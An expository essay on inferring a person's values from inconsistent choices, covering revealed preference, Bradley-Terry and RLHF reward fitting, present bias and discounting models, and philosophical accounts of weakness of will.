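# Inferring what a person values from inconsistent choices

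## What choices must be like to reveal a preference

Preference inference means working out what a person values from what she chooses. Economists infer demand and welfare from purchases, psychologists study how people infer one another's wants from behaviour, and engineers fit models to clicks, demonstrations and ratings so that software can serve its users. Most of these methods assume that a single consistent set of preferences lies behind the choices, but human behaviour often fits this assumption badly. People order a salad in the morning and want the burger at noon; they smoke every day and wish they didn't. Time inconsistency means preferring one course of action in advance and another when the moment comes, with no new information. Weakness of will, which philosophers also call akrasia, means acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best. Either one gives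 an observer conflicting evidence, and the observer must decide which choices, if any, show what the person values.

### Preference orderings and utility

In economics, a preference always compares two things. Border's *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (2012) gives the example of someone who says he prefers to ride his motorcycle, but who has not expressed a preference until he names the alternative. A preference also belongs to a particular person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes "she prefers X to Y" from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y.

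A person's comparisons form a preference ordering if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, she considers one at least as good as the other (she may be indifferent). They are transitive if, whenever she considers x at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, she also considers x at least as good as z.

Real people's preferences can violate both completeness and transitivity. Border remarks that if he were offered a holiday in Cork or in Ayr, he might have no feeling about how the two compare, which is different from liking them equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a failure of transitivity with a shopper whose preferences among three boxes of Christmas ornaments form a cycle. Each box has a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green one, and box 3 to box 1 for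 its blue one. In each comparison, the balls of the other two colours seem equally attractive to her.

The classic objection to such a circle is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A, trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less. Philosophers dispute the argument's premise that she would keep paying regardless of how the earlier trades went.

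An ordering over finitely many options can always take the form of numbers. Give each option a score equal to the number of options that it is at least as good as, itself included. Suppose x is at least as good as y. By transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x scores no lower. If x is strictly better, x scores higher, because x counts towards its own score and not towards y's. The scores are a utility function: higher numbers go to better options and equal numbers to options that tie. Only their order means anything, so 3, 2, 1 and 300, 2, 1 represent the same preferences. (With infinitely many options the construction can break down. Border shows that no utility function represents a ranking of points on a plane in which the first coordinate always takes priority over the second.)

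*Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015) states that a ranking of a finite set has a utility function if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. The "only if" part holds because any two numbers can be compared and numerical order is transitive. Any method that returns one number per option therefore assumes a complete and transitive ranking before the first choice is observed.

### From choices to an ordering

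Nobody can observe a preference ordering directly, so economists infer it from choices. They use the principle of revealed preference, which Border traces to Paul Samuelson: if someone takes x when she could have had y, they infer that she likes x at least as much as y. This inference is only safe if her choices do not contradict one another. The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) is the minimum requirement: if she chooses x when y is available, she never chooses y from a set that also contains x. Someone who picks x from {x, y, z} and y from {x, y} violates it. This version of the axiom assumes that she picks exactly one option each time. If she may declare several options equally acceptable, Samuelson's idea has four versions, which Border lists.

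According to Schenone (2023), if a person's choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), the revealed preference is complete and transitive, and it accounts for the choices. If the choices violate WARP, the revealed preference fails to be complete and transitive, fails to account for the choices, or both, and the violation alone does not show which.

To get from WARP to an ordering, the observer needs to see choices from every menu of two options and every menu of three. Suppose a person chooses x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. Her choices form a cycle, but they don't violate WARP because no pair of options appears in more than one menu. Any choice from {x, y, z} would violate it, because she has already rejected each option in one of the pairs. Ten options make 45 pairs and 120 triples, which is far fewer than the 1,023 possible menus but still more than anyone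 is likely to record about a single shopper.

Even a full record of someone's choices would need interpreting. Dean imagines buying a bottle in a large wine shop. It is almost certainly not his favourite wine in the shop, because he has not looked at every shelf. In his view, inferring a preference from a choice relies on a model of how people choose, and that model can be false. Border raises a different worry. If someone at a cafeteria has a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday, an observer can read these as three choices from one menu or as one choice of a three-day plan. If the observer describes the options finely enough, such as "sushi on a Wednesday", no behaviour is ever inconsistent, but then one day's lunch is no evidence about the next.

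Passing the test does not make a preference sensible, either. Border gives the example of someone terrified of odd numbers, whose choices of $2 over $1,001 and $1,001 over $1 fit an ordering perfectly.

### How learning methods recover a reward

Machine learning inherited this picture. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that the main techniques for teaching AI systems what people want describe a person as approximately maximising a sum of rewards. A reward function is the set of numbers that a learning method assigns to states or actions to stand for what she wants. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes the other way: Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define it as extracting a reward function from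 observed, optimal behaviour. In outline:

1. Describe the person's situation: the states she can be in, the actions open to her in each, and where each action leads.
2. Propose a reward function.
3. Work out how someone with that reward would behave, using a model of how people turn rewards into actions.
4. Compare the result with what she did, and favour the reward functions under which her actual behaviour was probable.

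In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use Bayesian inference for the last step. They start with a probability distribution over possible utility functions, then use the observed choices to update it towards the functions that made those choices likely. The answer need not be unique. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the reward can remain undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

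Most of the trouble enters at the third step. People plainly do not always take the best option, so the usual model lets them err. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option c with probability

P(c) ∝ exp(β · U(c)),

where U(c) is the option's value to her (its expected value, if the outcome is uncertain) and β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably she picks the best. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows without limit, she never misses.

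With only two options, say cake and fruit, the rule becomes

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), with d = β · (U(cake) − U(fruit)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Here d is the logarithm of P(cake)/P(fruit), the log-odds of cake. For a single pair, the best-fitting d is the log of the ratio of the two counts. For many items, a program adjusts one number per item until the recorded comparisons are as probable as possible. Only differences between the numbers matter, and their scale includes β. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of AI systems use the same model to fit a reward to people's comparisons of pairs of outputs, then train the system to produce outputs that score well.

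Both methods treat choosing the worse option as a random slip. The probability of a slip depends only on β and the gap in value, not on the hour, the wording of the question or how hungry she is. Since β is never negative, the better of two options always has at least an even chance of being chosen, so a large enough majority for cake can only mean that cake is worth more to her. Evans and colleagues object that most human errors are not random slips of this kind. If a persistent bias keeps someone from choosing the option she prefers, anyone using a method that allows only for random noise will conclude that she doesn't prefer it.

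### Cake on the spot, fruit a day ahead

In an invented example, a person picks cake over fruit 7 times in 10 when she chooses on the spot and 2 times in 10 when she chooses a day ahead. An analyst fits the Bradley-Terry model to each set of choices separately, then to both sets together.

| Choices in the data | Times she took cake | Fitted log-odds for cake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on the spot | 7 of 10 | +0.85 |
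| 10 a day ahead | 2 of 10 | −1.39 |
| 10 on the spot and 10 a day ahead | 9 of 20 | −0.20 |
| 30 on the spot and 10 a day ahead | 23 of 40 | +0.30 |

With equal numbers of each kind of choice, she appears to prefer fruit. With three times as many on-the-spot choices, made at the same rate, she appears to prefer cake. Nothing about her differs between the last two rows, but the learned preference depends on when the data were gathered, and it switches from fruit to cake once on-the-spot choices pass 60 per cent of the total.

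Ten choices of each kind are a small sample. If she took cake at one constant rate near one half, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, between two batches of ten about 4 times in 100. But if the rates hold up, collecting more data in the same proportions only makes the analyst more confident of whichever answer the proportions had already fixed. Letting her be noisier in one setting than in the other doesn't help either, because a smaller β moves the log-odds towards zero but no permissible β changes their sign.

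The pooled model also predicts badly. Fitted to the twenty choices, it gives a 45 per cent chance of cake in both settings, where the true figures are 70 and 20 per cent. An analyst who recorded the time of each choice could fit a separate reward for each setting and predict her choices well. But the two rewards would have opposite signs, and he could not tell from the fit which one reflects what she values.

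### Kinds of inconsistency

A person's choices might conflict because of factual mistakes as well as time inconsistency. Bernheim, an economist who studies how to judge welfare when choices conflict, gives the example of Norma, whose taste in fruit is steady. She picks a yellow box over a red one because she remembers bananas in the yellow one. That box actually holds pears, which she likes less than the apples in the red one.

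| Kind | What marks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Slips with no pattern | She means to press "tea" and presses "coffee" |
| False belief | She is wrong about what an option contains or leads to | Norma takes the yellow box, expecting bananas |
| Change of mind | New information or a lasting change of taste; she stands by the later choice | A steak-eater reads about farming and turns vegetarian |
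| Frame-dependence | The choice shifts with a feature of the situation that seems irrelevant to her good | She values the same mug at $3 or $5, depending on how the seller asks |
| Cycle | Each pairwise choice makes sense, but together they form no ranking | The three ornament boxes |
| Time inconsistency | Her preference reverses as the moment approaches, with no new information | She prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, then takes the $100 on day 30 |
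| Weakness of will | She acts against the judgement that she holds as she acts | Fork in hand, she thinks fruit would be better, and eats the cake |

These kinds of inconsistency overlap. An analyst who thinks the time of choosing has no bearing on what is good for the chooser can treat time inconsistency as a case of frame-dependence. And the choices of the woman who picks fruit a day ahead but eats cake on the day don't show whether she is weak-willed or sincerely judges, while the cake is in front of her, that cake is best.

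Choices often fit several explanations at once. In an example from Evans and colleagues, someone walks to a vegetarian café by a needlessly long route. She may have wanted to avoid passing a donut shop that would tempt her, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop along the way without knowing that it had closed. Her favourite is the café under the first explanation and the noodle shop under the second, and we can't tell from one walk which is right.

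### Predicting, advising and acting for someone

How much this matters depends on what the inference is for. Someone who only wants to predict the cake-eater's choices, such as a canteen manager placing an order, needs only the two rates, 70 per cent on the spot and 20 per cent a day ahead. But predicting her choices well is weak evidence of having found her values. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still fail to identify what the smoker values.

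Advising her takes more, because advice has to address what she cares about. If her choices conflict because of a false belief, the adviser may only need to correct it, for example by telling Norma about the pears. If she knows all the facts, he can describe the pattern to her (fruit when she plans, cake when she doesn't) and let her decide what to make of it, and she can correct him if he has misread her.

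Acting for her removes that check. Whoever does her shopping has to treat some of her choices as a guide to what is good for her. Bernheim sets out the premises that standard welfare economics uses to justify this: each person is the best judge of her own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern her judgements, and those preferences guide her choices. He accepts the first with qualifications but rejects the second, because he doubts that people have a ready-made preference ordering at all. Without the second premise, the rule "buy what she would choose" has no single answer for the cake-eater, because her choice depends on when someone asks her. Buying both cake and fruit isn't neutral either, because she then chooses on the spot, and seven times in ten she eats the cake.

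## Time inconsistency and present bias

Someone who chooses fruit a day ahead but cake on the spot may be giving extra weight to whatever is immediate. Economists call this present bias, and it is their standard explanation of time inconsistency. If this explanation is right, an observer who knows how strong the bias is can correct for it when inferring what the person values. But people whose preferences never change can show the same reversal, and correcting their choices for present bias introduces an error.

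### Discount functions

A discount function d(t) is the weight that a person now gives to a reward t periods away, with d(0) = 1. She values a sequence of rewards x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on at the sum of d(t) · xₜ. Three such functions matter here:

- **Exponential:** d(t) = γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. Every extra period of delay cuts a reward's value by the same proportion.
- **Hyperbolic:** d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), with k above 0. The first periods of delay cut the value by a larger proportion than later ones do.
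- **Quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta:** d(t) = β · δ^t for every future period, and 1 for the present. Here δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor, and β scales down the whole future relative to now. A β below 1 means present bias. At β = 1 only exponential discounting is left.

Suppose someone can have $100 on one day or $110 the next, and her enjoyment on the day she receives the money is proportional to the amount. With invented parameters, she values the two amounts as follows.

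| Days until the $100 | Exponential, γ = 0.95 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.9, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.5 against 22.4: waits | 14.3 against 15.3: waits | 90 against 99: waits |
| 3 | 85.7 against 89.6: waits | 62.5 against 61.1: takes $100 | 90 against 99: waits |
| 0 | 100 against 104.5: waits | 100 against 91.7: takes $100 | 100 against 99: takes $100 |

The hyperbolic discounter changes her mind five days before the $100 is due, while the quasi-hyperbolic discounter does so only on the day itself. An observer who treats a choice made three days ahead as made "in advance" will therefore be right about the quasi-hyperbolic discounter but wrong about the hyperbolic one, who has already changed her mind.

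Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call a discount function temporally consistent if a person who prefers one sequence of rewards to another when both start now would still prefer it if both started any number of periods later. They cite a 1955 proof by the economist Robert Strotz that only exponential discounting meets this condition.

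Suppose a person is choosing between a reward of size a and a reward of size b one period later, and d(n) is the weight she gives to a reward n periods away. If the first reward is available now, she is indifferent when a = d(1) · b. If it is n periods away, she is indifferent when a = [d(n+1)/d(n)] · b. If d(1) and d(n+1)/d(n) differ, her preference reverses for any a between the two thresholds. Ruling out every reversal requires d(n+1)/d(n) to be the same number γ for all n, so d(n) = γ^n. For the hyperbolic function, the ratio rises towards 1 as n grows, so she is more patient about rewards in the distant future than about rewards available today.

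### Three ways to go to the gym

Skalse and Abate illustrate the consequences with the example of a gym. A person can buy a membership, with a reward of −1, or go home. If she buys it, she can then exercise, with a reward of −16, or go home. If she exercises, she then receives a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0. She discounts with d(t) = 1/(1 + t), so at the start she gives the three steps weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

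- Before she buys, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1.
- Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1.

The only change is that the cost and benefit of exercising are both one step closer. This doubles the weighted cost from 8 to 16 but raises the weighted benefit only from 10 to 15.

Her choice depends on how she deals with her own inconsistency. A resolute agent keeps to the plan that looked best at the start, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive agent takes the first step of whichever plan looks best at each moment, without noticing that she may not take the second. She buys the membership and then goes home, which leaves her worse off by 1. A sophisticated agent foresees that she would go home instead of exercising, so she doesn't buy the membership. Skalse and Abate prove that all three behave identically under exponential discounting.

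All three agents have the same reward function. An observer who assumes exponential discounting can explain the sophisticated agent's choices, but he will conclude that exercise isn't worth the trouble to her. The naive agent should puzzle him, because an exponential discounter values the plan at −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ), which can be positive only if −16 + 30γ is positive, and in that case she exercises once she has joined. Knowing that someone discounts hyperbolically isn't enough either, because the observer also has to know which of the three agents she is. Even then, unlimited data can leave the reward undetermined.

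The sophisticated agent would also benefit from commitment, meaning any arrangement that restricts her later choices. Before joining, she would pay up to 1 extra for a contract that forced her to exercise. The resolute and naive agents would pay nothing for it, since both expect to exercise anyway.

### How strong the bias is in people

Many experiments test how delays affect people's choices between rewards. In one, described in the Columbia University lecture notes *Time Preferences*, 60 per cent of thirsty subjects chose juice immediately over twice as much juice in five minutes. When both options were delayed by another 20 minutes, only 30 per cent chose the smaller amount. *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* reports that 34 of 36 subjects switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both delays got shorter.

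These results amount to time inconsistency only if people would answer the same question the same way on another date. Someone who is short of money this week but not next month might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, prefer the $110 when both payments are a month away, and still prefer it a month later. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, designed experiments to separate reversals that occur when both payments are delayed from reversals that occur when people choose between the same payments again at a later date.

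A more direct test is to ask people to choose twice, at different times, between options for the same date. *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) discusses a well-known experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen let people choose a snack a week ahead, then surprised them on the day with a chance to change it. About 50 per cent chose a healthy snack in advance, and about 20 per cent did on the day.

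In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) asked people to divide tedious tasks between two dates, first in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. People planned to do about half the work on the earlier date, but cut that to about 45 per cent when it came. This was clear present bias, whereas a companion experiment with money found very little inconsistency.

The largest pool of estimates is in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019), which collects 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. In each study, people split a budget of money or work between two dates at varying rates of interest. About 77 per cent of the estimates are below 1. When Imai and colleagues allow for differences between studies, β averages 0.95 overall, 0.98 for money (not distinguishable from 1) and 0.88 for effort. The effort figure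 comes from only 24 estimates in nine studies.

The estimate of β for effort may also be too low. Imai and colleagues found that less precise estimates tend to lie further below 1, a sign that researchers report present bias more readily than its absence. Two corrections for this give 0.90 and 0.93. A third, which extrapolates to a perfectly precise study, gives 0.99, which may mean there is no present bias.

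A β of 0.9 is a modest bias. With δ = 1, someone with that β plans to do a task whenever the later benefit exceeds the cost, and backs out only if the benefit is less than about 1.11 times the cost. In the gym example the benefit is nearly twice the cost, so she would go. An observer who blamed present bias for every abandoned plan would have to assume a much stronger bias than these experiments typically find.

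But estimates vary widely around these averages, in part because of how the experiments are run. People don't have to spend money on the day they receive it, so their choices between dated payments are weak evidence of when they want to enjoy things. Among the money studies, Imai and colleagues found more present bias where subjects got the "immediate" payment by the end of the session than where it came later the same day. Experimenters also usually pick at random which of a subject's decisions will count, to give her a reason to answer each one truthfully. Reddinger (2025) had workers allocate thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when their choice was certain to count. If this result replicates, the published averages for effort may understate present bias outside the laboratory.

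People also differ in how well they predict their own choices. Cerrone and her co-authors (2026) paid online participants to transcribe strings of characters over three days and asked them to predict their own later choices. Participants chose 14 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, but had predicted a gap of 10 per cent. This puts them between the naive and the sophisticated agent, though closer to the sophisticated one. The estimates of β were between 0.70 and 0.79 for effort, a stronger bias than the pooled average, and around 1 for money.

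### Reversals caused by new information

A person may reverse her choice because her circumstances or information changed in the meantime. For example, she may have just eaten a salad or learned that tomorrow will be busy. The Columbia University notes give the usual reply that such changes should shift choices in all directions, whereas people's choices in experiments mostly shift in the same direction.

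Strack and Taubinsky show that this reply fails by constructing a population that reproduces the snack result without any time inconsistency. Each person has a 20 per cent chance of feeling gorged at the time of eating. If she does, she prefers the healthy snack by 5 units; otherwise she prefers the unhealthy one by 1 unit. If she can't tell a week ahead how she will feel, she weighs 0.2 × 5 = 1 against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and picks the healthy snack. Suppose 38 people in 100 can't tell and the other 62 can. A week ahead, the 38 and a fifth of the 62 choose the healthy snack, about 50 in total. On the day, only 20 do. About 30 people have switched to the unhealthy snack, and nobody has switched the other way.

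The later choice is better informed here, so an observer who held these people to their plans would give 30 of them a snack they like less.

The problem extends beyond snacks. Strack and Taubinsky prove that when a person chooses between two options, her rankings rule out time consistency only if she prefers x in advance and y on every later occasion. If she sometimes prefers x later, those occasions may matter enough to her to make x the better choice in advance. The result also holds for choices along a scale, such as how much work to do today, provided that she has one favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this type with such a stark reversal.

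Estimates of β are just as fragile. Strack and Taubinsky consider a person who plans to do half the work on the first day but then assigns that day 45 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. They compute the β that fits these results under different assumptions about what she learns on the first day. In the table, γ now stands for how steeply the disutility of work rises with its amount (squared or cubed).

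| What she learns on the first day | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How hard each day's work will be, the two days being unrelated | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| The same, but a hard first day makes an equally hard second day likely | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| How hard the first day is; a hard one foretells an even harder second | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| How hard the first day is; a hard one foretells a milder second | 0.56 | 0.15 |

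Every row fits the results exactly. Researchers have generally made the first row's assumption, which implies present bias, but under others the same person is biased towards the future. Strack and Taubinsky also find that stable differences between people explain only a small part of the variation in how they revise their choices, so passing circumstances could explain much of the rest.

### Noisy foresight

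Present bias can also appear in someone who is perfectly patient but can't picture the future clearly. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, work out what such a person would do:

1. She imagines a reward t periods away whose true value is u, and her impression s equals u plus random noise. The noise has no bias, but its variance grows in proportion to t.
2. From experience, she knows that rewards of this kind have an average value μ and a certain spread around it.
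3. She combines the two by Bayes' rule, which gives an estimate of μ + D(t) · (s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α is the variance of the noise per period divided by the variance of the rewards.

The less she trusts her impression, the closer her estimate stays to the average. If that average is zero, her estimate of a distant reward's value is D(t) · u on average, the hyperbolic formula with α in place of k. If two rewards are truly worth 100 and 110 to her and α is 0.2, her average estimates are exactly the figures in the hyperbolic column of the first table. She tends to choose the larger reward a month ahead and the smaller one on the day, although she does not discount the future.

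Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who spots a pothole in the distance. Swerving now would be as bad for her as 2 units of damage. The pothole would do 4 units, but most potholes do about 1, and from this far away she gives her own impression only a tenth of the weight and the typical pothole the rest. Her average estimate of the damage is 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3, so she drives on and hits it. Her choice doesn't show that she cares less about damage because it is a few seconds in the future.

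Doubt about whether a reward will arrive has a similar effect. If a promised reward has a known, constant risk of vanishing, a patient person discounts it exponentially. If she doesn't know the risk, her discount rate falls with the delay, because the longer a reward has remained available, the more likely it is that the risk is low. Some experimenters try to reduce this doubt by giving subjects a business card so they can get in touch if the money doesn't come.

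### Telling the explanations apart

Demand for commitment seems like the natural test for present bias. A sophisticated person with present bias has a reason to pay for restrictions on her later choices. Someone who expects better information later has no such reason, and neither does Gabaix and Laibson's patient agent, who expects to judge the options more accurately as they get closer.

In field studies, some people have put savings out of their own reach or signed up for contracts that gave them stronger incentives to work. But Gabaix and Laibson judge demand for commitment to be weak overall. Businesses sell little commitment for its own sake, with exceptions such as personal trainers and website-blocking apps. In most experiments, people want commitment only mildly and will pay little or nothing for it.

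Weak demand for commitment fits noisy foresight, but it also fits naive present bias, because a naive agent sees no need to commit. A sophisticated agent may also refuse if she thinks she might need the flexibility. Carrera and colleagues found in 2022 that making people more aware of their inconsistency can reduce their demand for commitment. So paying for commitment is some evidence of present bias, but declining it is weak evidence either way. Strack and Taubinsky added data on commitment to the results of Augenblick and colleagues, and this hardly narrowed the range of time preferences that fit.

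Prices are more informative than rankings. In the 2026 version of their paper, Strack and Taubinsky show that an analyst can identify time inconsistency if people can price the options in something whose value to them stays the same between the two decisions, such as money in the distant future. In the snack example, if one unit of value equals $1 of such money, a person who doesn't know a week ahead how she will feel would pay 20 cents then to have the healthy snack rather than the unhealthy one. On the day, she will pay $1 for the unhealthy snack with probability 0.8 and $5 for the healthy one with probability 0.2, an average of 20 cents for the healthy one. She usually switches, but her average price stays the same. If she had present bias, she would give distant money less weight against a snack in her hand than against a snack next week, and the average would change.

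This test assumes that she forecasts her own moods correctly. A person who overestimates how often she will feel gorged would fail it without any present bias. The experiment by Cerrone and her co-authors comes closer to this design than the snack study, since participants chose how much to work at several rates of pay and received all of the money on the third day. This makes their finding of present bias over effort harder to explain by new information alone.

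An experimenter can test for noisy foresight by varying how well people can picture the outcome. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, who gave some subjects an hour to think before they divided work between now and later. Those subjects' measured discount rate was 16 percentage points lower. They also cite Blanchard and Hayden's finding that monkeys act as if they discount by 10 per cent per second in an abstract task on a screen, but very little in a foraging task with the same timing. The first result is ambiguous, because the hour may simply have let a temptation fade. The monkeys' behaviour is harder to explain by a fixed present bias, which should have appeared in both tasks.

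The cake-eater has presumably eaten plenty of cake before, so poor foresight is an unlikely reason for her reversal. Hunger is a more likely one. An observer could check this by recording when she last ate and asking her at both times how much she would pay to have the fruit instead.

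## Weakness of will

Present bias changes what a person prefers as the moment approaches. But the cake-eater may judge all along, even while eating the cake, that fruit would be better. If so, her choice doesn't show what she thinks best even at the moment she makes it. Philosophers have long doubted that anyone can act this way. Plato's Socrates claimed that nobody keeps doing something while believing that a better option is open to her.

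### Davidson's puzzle

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare agreed with Socrates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), Hare thought that sincerely judging "I ought to do this" includes telling oneself to do it, and that someone who sincerely tells herself to do something does it if she can. On this view, a person's free choices reveal her value judgements by definition. Economists who infer preferences from choices usually make the weaker claim that a choice is evidence of a preference.

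Hare explained apparent exceptions by saying that either the person could not help what she did, or she was using "ought" in inverted commas, to report what other people think. J. L. Austin's example of a greedy diner suggests that these explanations don't cover every case. An ice-cream dessert has one segment for each guest, and the diner takes two. He may be going against his own principles, but he gives in to temptation calmly, without losing control or snatching at the food.

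In a 1970 paper, Donald Davidson defined the disputed kind of action. A person acts akratically in doing b if she does b intentionally, believes she could do a instead, and judges that, all things considered, a would be better. Two plausible principles seem to make this impossible:

- P1: If she wants to do a more than b, and believes she is free to do either, then she will intentionally do a if she intentionally does either.
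- P2: If she judges that a would be better than b, then she wants to do a more than b.

Suppose she judges fruit better than cake. By P2 she wants fruit more, and by P1 she eats the fruit if she intentionally eats either. So she never intentionally eats the cake while judging fruit better. Yet Davidson was certain that people do intentionally act against their better judgment.

His solution was to separate two judgements. One is relative to her reasons ("in light of everything I have considered, fruit looks better"), and the other is unconditional ("fruit is better"). P2 concerns the unconditional judgement, whereas the definition of akratic action concerns the relative one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the akratic person to Hercule Poirot, who can grant that the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard is the murderer. Similarly,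 she can grant that her reasons together favour fruit without concluding that fruit is better.

She doesn't contradict herself, but Davidson still considers her irrational because she violates his principle of continence, which is to do what you judge best on the basis of all available relevant reasons. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that she may base her unconditional judgement on only some of her reasons, such as how good the cake tastes. So if Davidson is right, eating the cake reveals one of her judgements, but not the one that takes all the relevant reasons into account.

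Many philosophers doubt that this covers the hardest cases. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Nothing suggests that Sam has stopped short of a conclusion, as Poirot has. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) objects that Davidson merely rephrases the problem, and proposes rejecting P2.

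Alfred Mele explains how P2 could fail. How strongly a person wants something can fail to match how highly she rates it, for instance because a reward is close. Immediacy could then cause akrasia by strengthening her desire for the cake without changing her judgement. Critics reply that it is hard to see how she acts freely if a desire can move her so independently of her judgement.

### Giving up a resolution

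Richard Holton thinks that philosophers writing about weakness of will have mistakenly focused on akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgment. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* he imagines a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but keeps eating it. The man is akratic whether or not he has ever resolved to stop. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps giving in to rare steaks, we would call him weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits that he never intended to stop, we would find him odd, perhaps blameworthy, but not weak-willed.

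For Holton, weakness of will is giving up a resolution too readily. A resolution is an intention that a person forms partly to defeat desires she expects to have later. She is weak-willed if she unreasonably revises it because of those same desires. If she merely switches restaurants because of a new desire, she is fickle. And if she resolves to go two days without water to see what it feels like, then drinks after a day because she is far thirstier than she expected, she isn't weak-willed, because holding out would just be stubborn. So an observer who sees someone break a resolution also has to decide whether breaking it was reasonable before calling her weak-willed in Holton's sense.

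Holton later moderated his claim about what "weakness of will" ordinarily means. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, he and May used experiments to study how people apply the phrase, and concluded that the ordinary notion is a loose cluster of features. But acting against one's present judgement, which is akrasia, is still distinct from acting against an earlier resolution, as in Holton's cases. Yao, in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, points out that someone can even be strong-willed in acting against her best judgement. An example would be a woman on the second day of the water fast who now thinks she ought to drink but holds out.

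Akrasia and broken resolutions often occur together, and often alongside compulsion, a change of mind or present bias. But each of the five can occur alone.

| What occurs | A case of it alone |
|---|---|
| Akrasia | A man thinks he should give up meat, has never resolved to, and orders the steak he always planned to order |
| Weakness of will in Holton's sense | In May a woman resolves not to book a winter ski trip, however good the brochures look. One arrives in June, she decides that the trip is a good idea after all, and she books it. A week later she is sorry |
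| Compulsion | An addict has an irresistible craving for a drug, approves of the craving, and thinks it best to take the drug |
| Change of mind | A runner plans to run tomorrow evening, breaks a leg in the morning, and stays at home |
| Present bias | A man prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30 he judges the $100 better and takes it, having resolved nothing |

The skier isn't akratic, because her judgement shifted along with her desire. Present bias doesn't explain her booking either, since the trip and the bill are months away in both May and June. She also hasn't changed her mind in the ordinary sense, because she learned nothing new and didn't stand by the decision.

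### Which side is the person's own

When someone's desire and judgement conflict, both are hers in an obvious sense. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) tries to say what could make one of them more truly hers. People have desires about what to do and desires about their desires. Frankfurt uses the term second-order volition for wanting a particular desire to move you to act. Merely wanting to have a desire isn't enough for a second-order volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand them better, without wanting to take the drug.

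Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. All three take the drug. But the unwilling addict has sided with his desire to refrain, so he can meaningfully say that he takes the drug against his will.

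Watson objects in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is just one more desire. A person might not care which of her second-order volitions is effective, and the same problem arises again at the third order. Frankfurt had already argued that a decisive commitment to one desire ends the series of higher-order desires. Watson considers this either arbitrary or an admission that what matters is the commitment rather than the order of the desire. He adds that people usually ask themselves which action is most worth doing, not which of their desires they want to be effective.

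Watson separates valuing from wanting. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so. A person's values are the principles and ends he would say define a good and defensible life if he were calm and not deceiving himself. Together with his factual beliefs, they produce his judgements about what to do. Watson concedes that the difference between valuing and wanting is hard to define in terms of behaviour. Valuing something partly involves wanting it, and wanting something means being disposed to try to get it, so an observer who sees a person try to get something may not be able to tell whether he values it or only wants it.

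Desires can also distort what a person says about her values. Watson notes that a desire may affect someone's judgement, so that she thinks its object worthwhile only while she craves it. This differs from valuing something whose worth depends on having an appetite. If the cake-eater thinks, even after a large meal, that cake is worth eating when one is hungry, she has a stable view about cake. If she thinks so only with a slice in front of her, and regrets it before and after, Watson would suspect that the craving is distorting her judgement.

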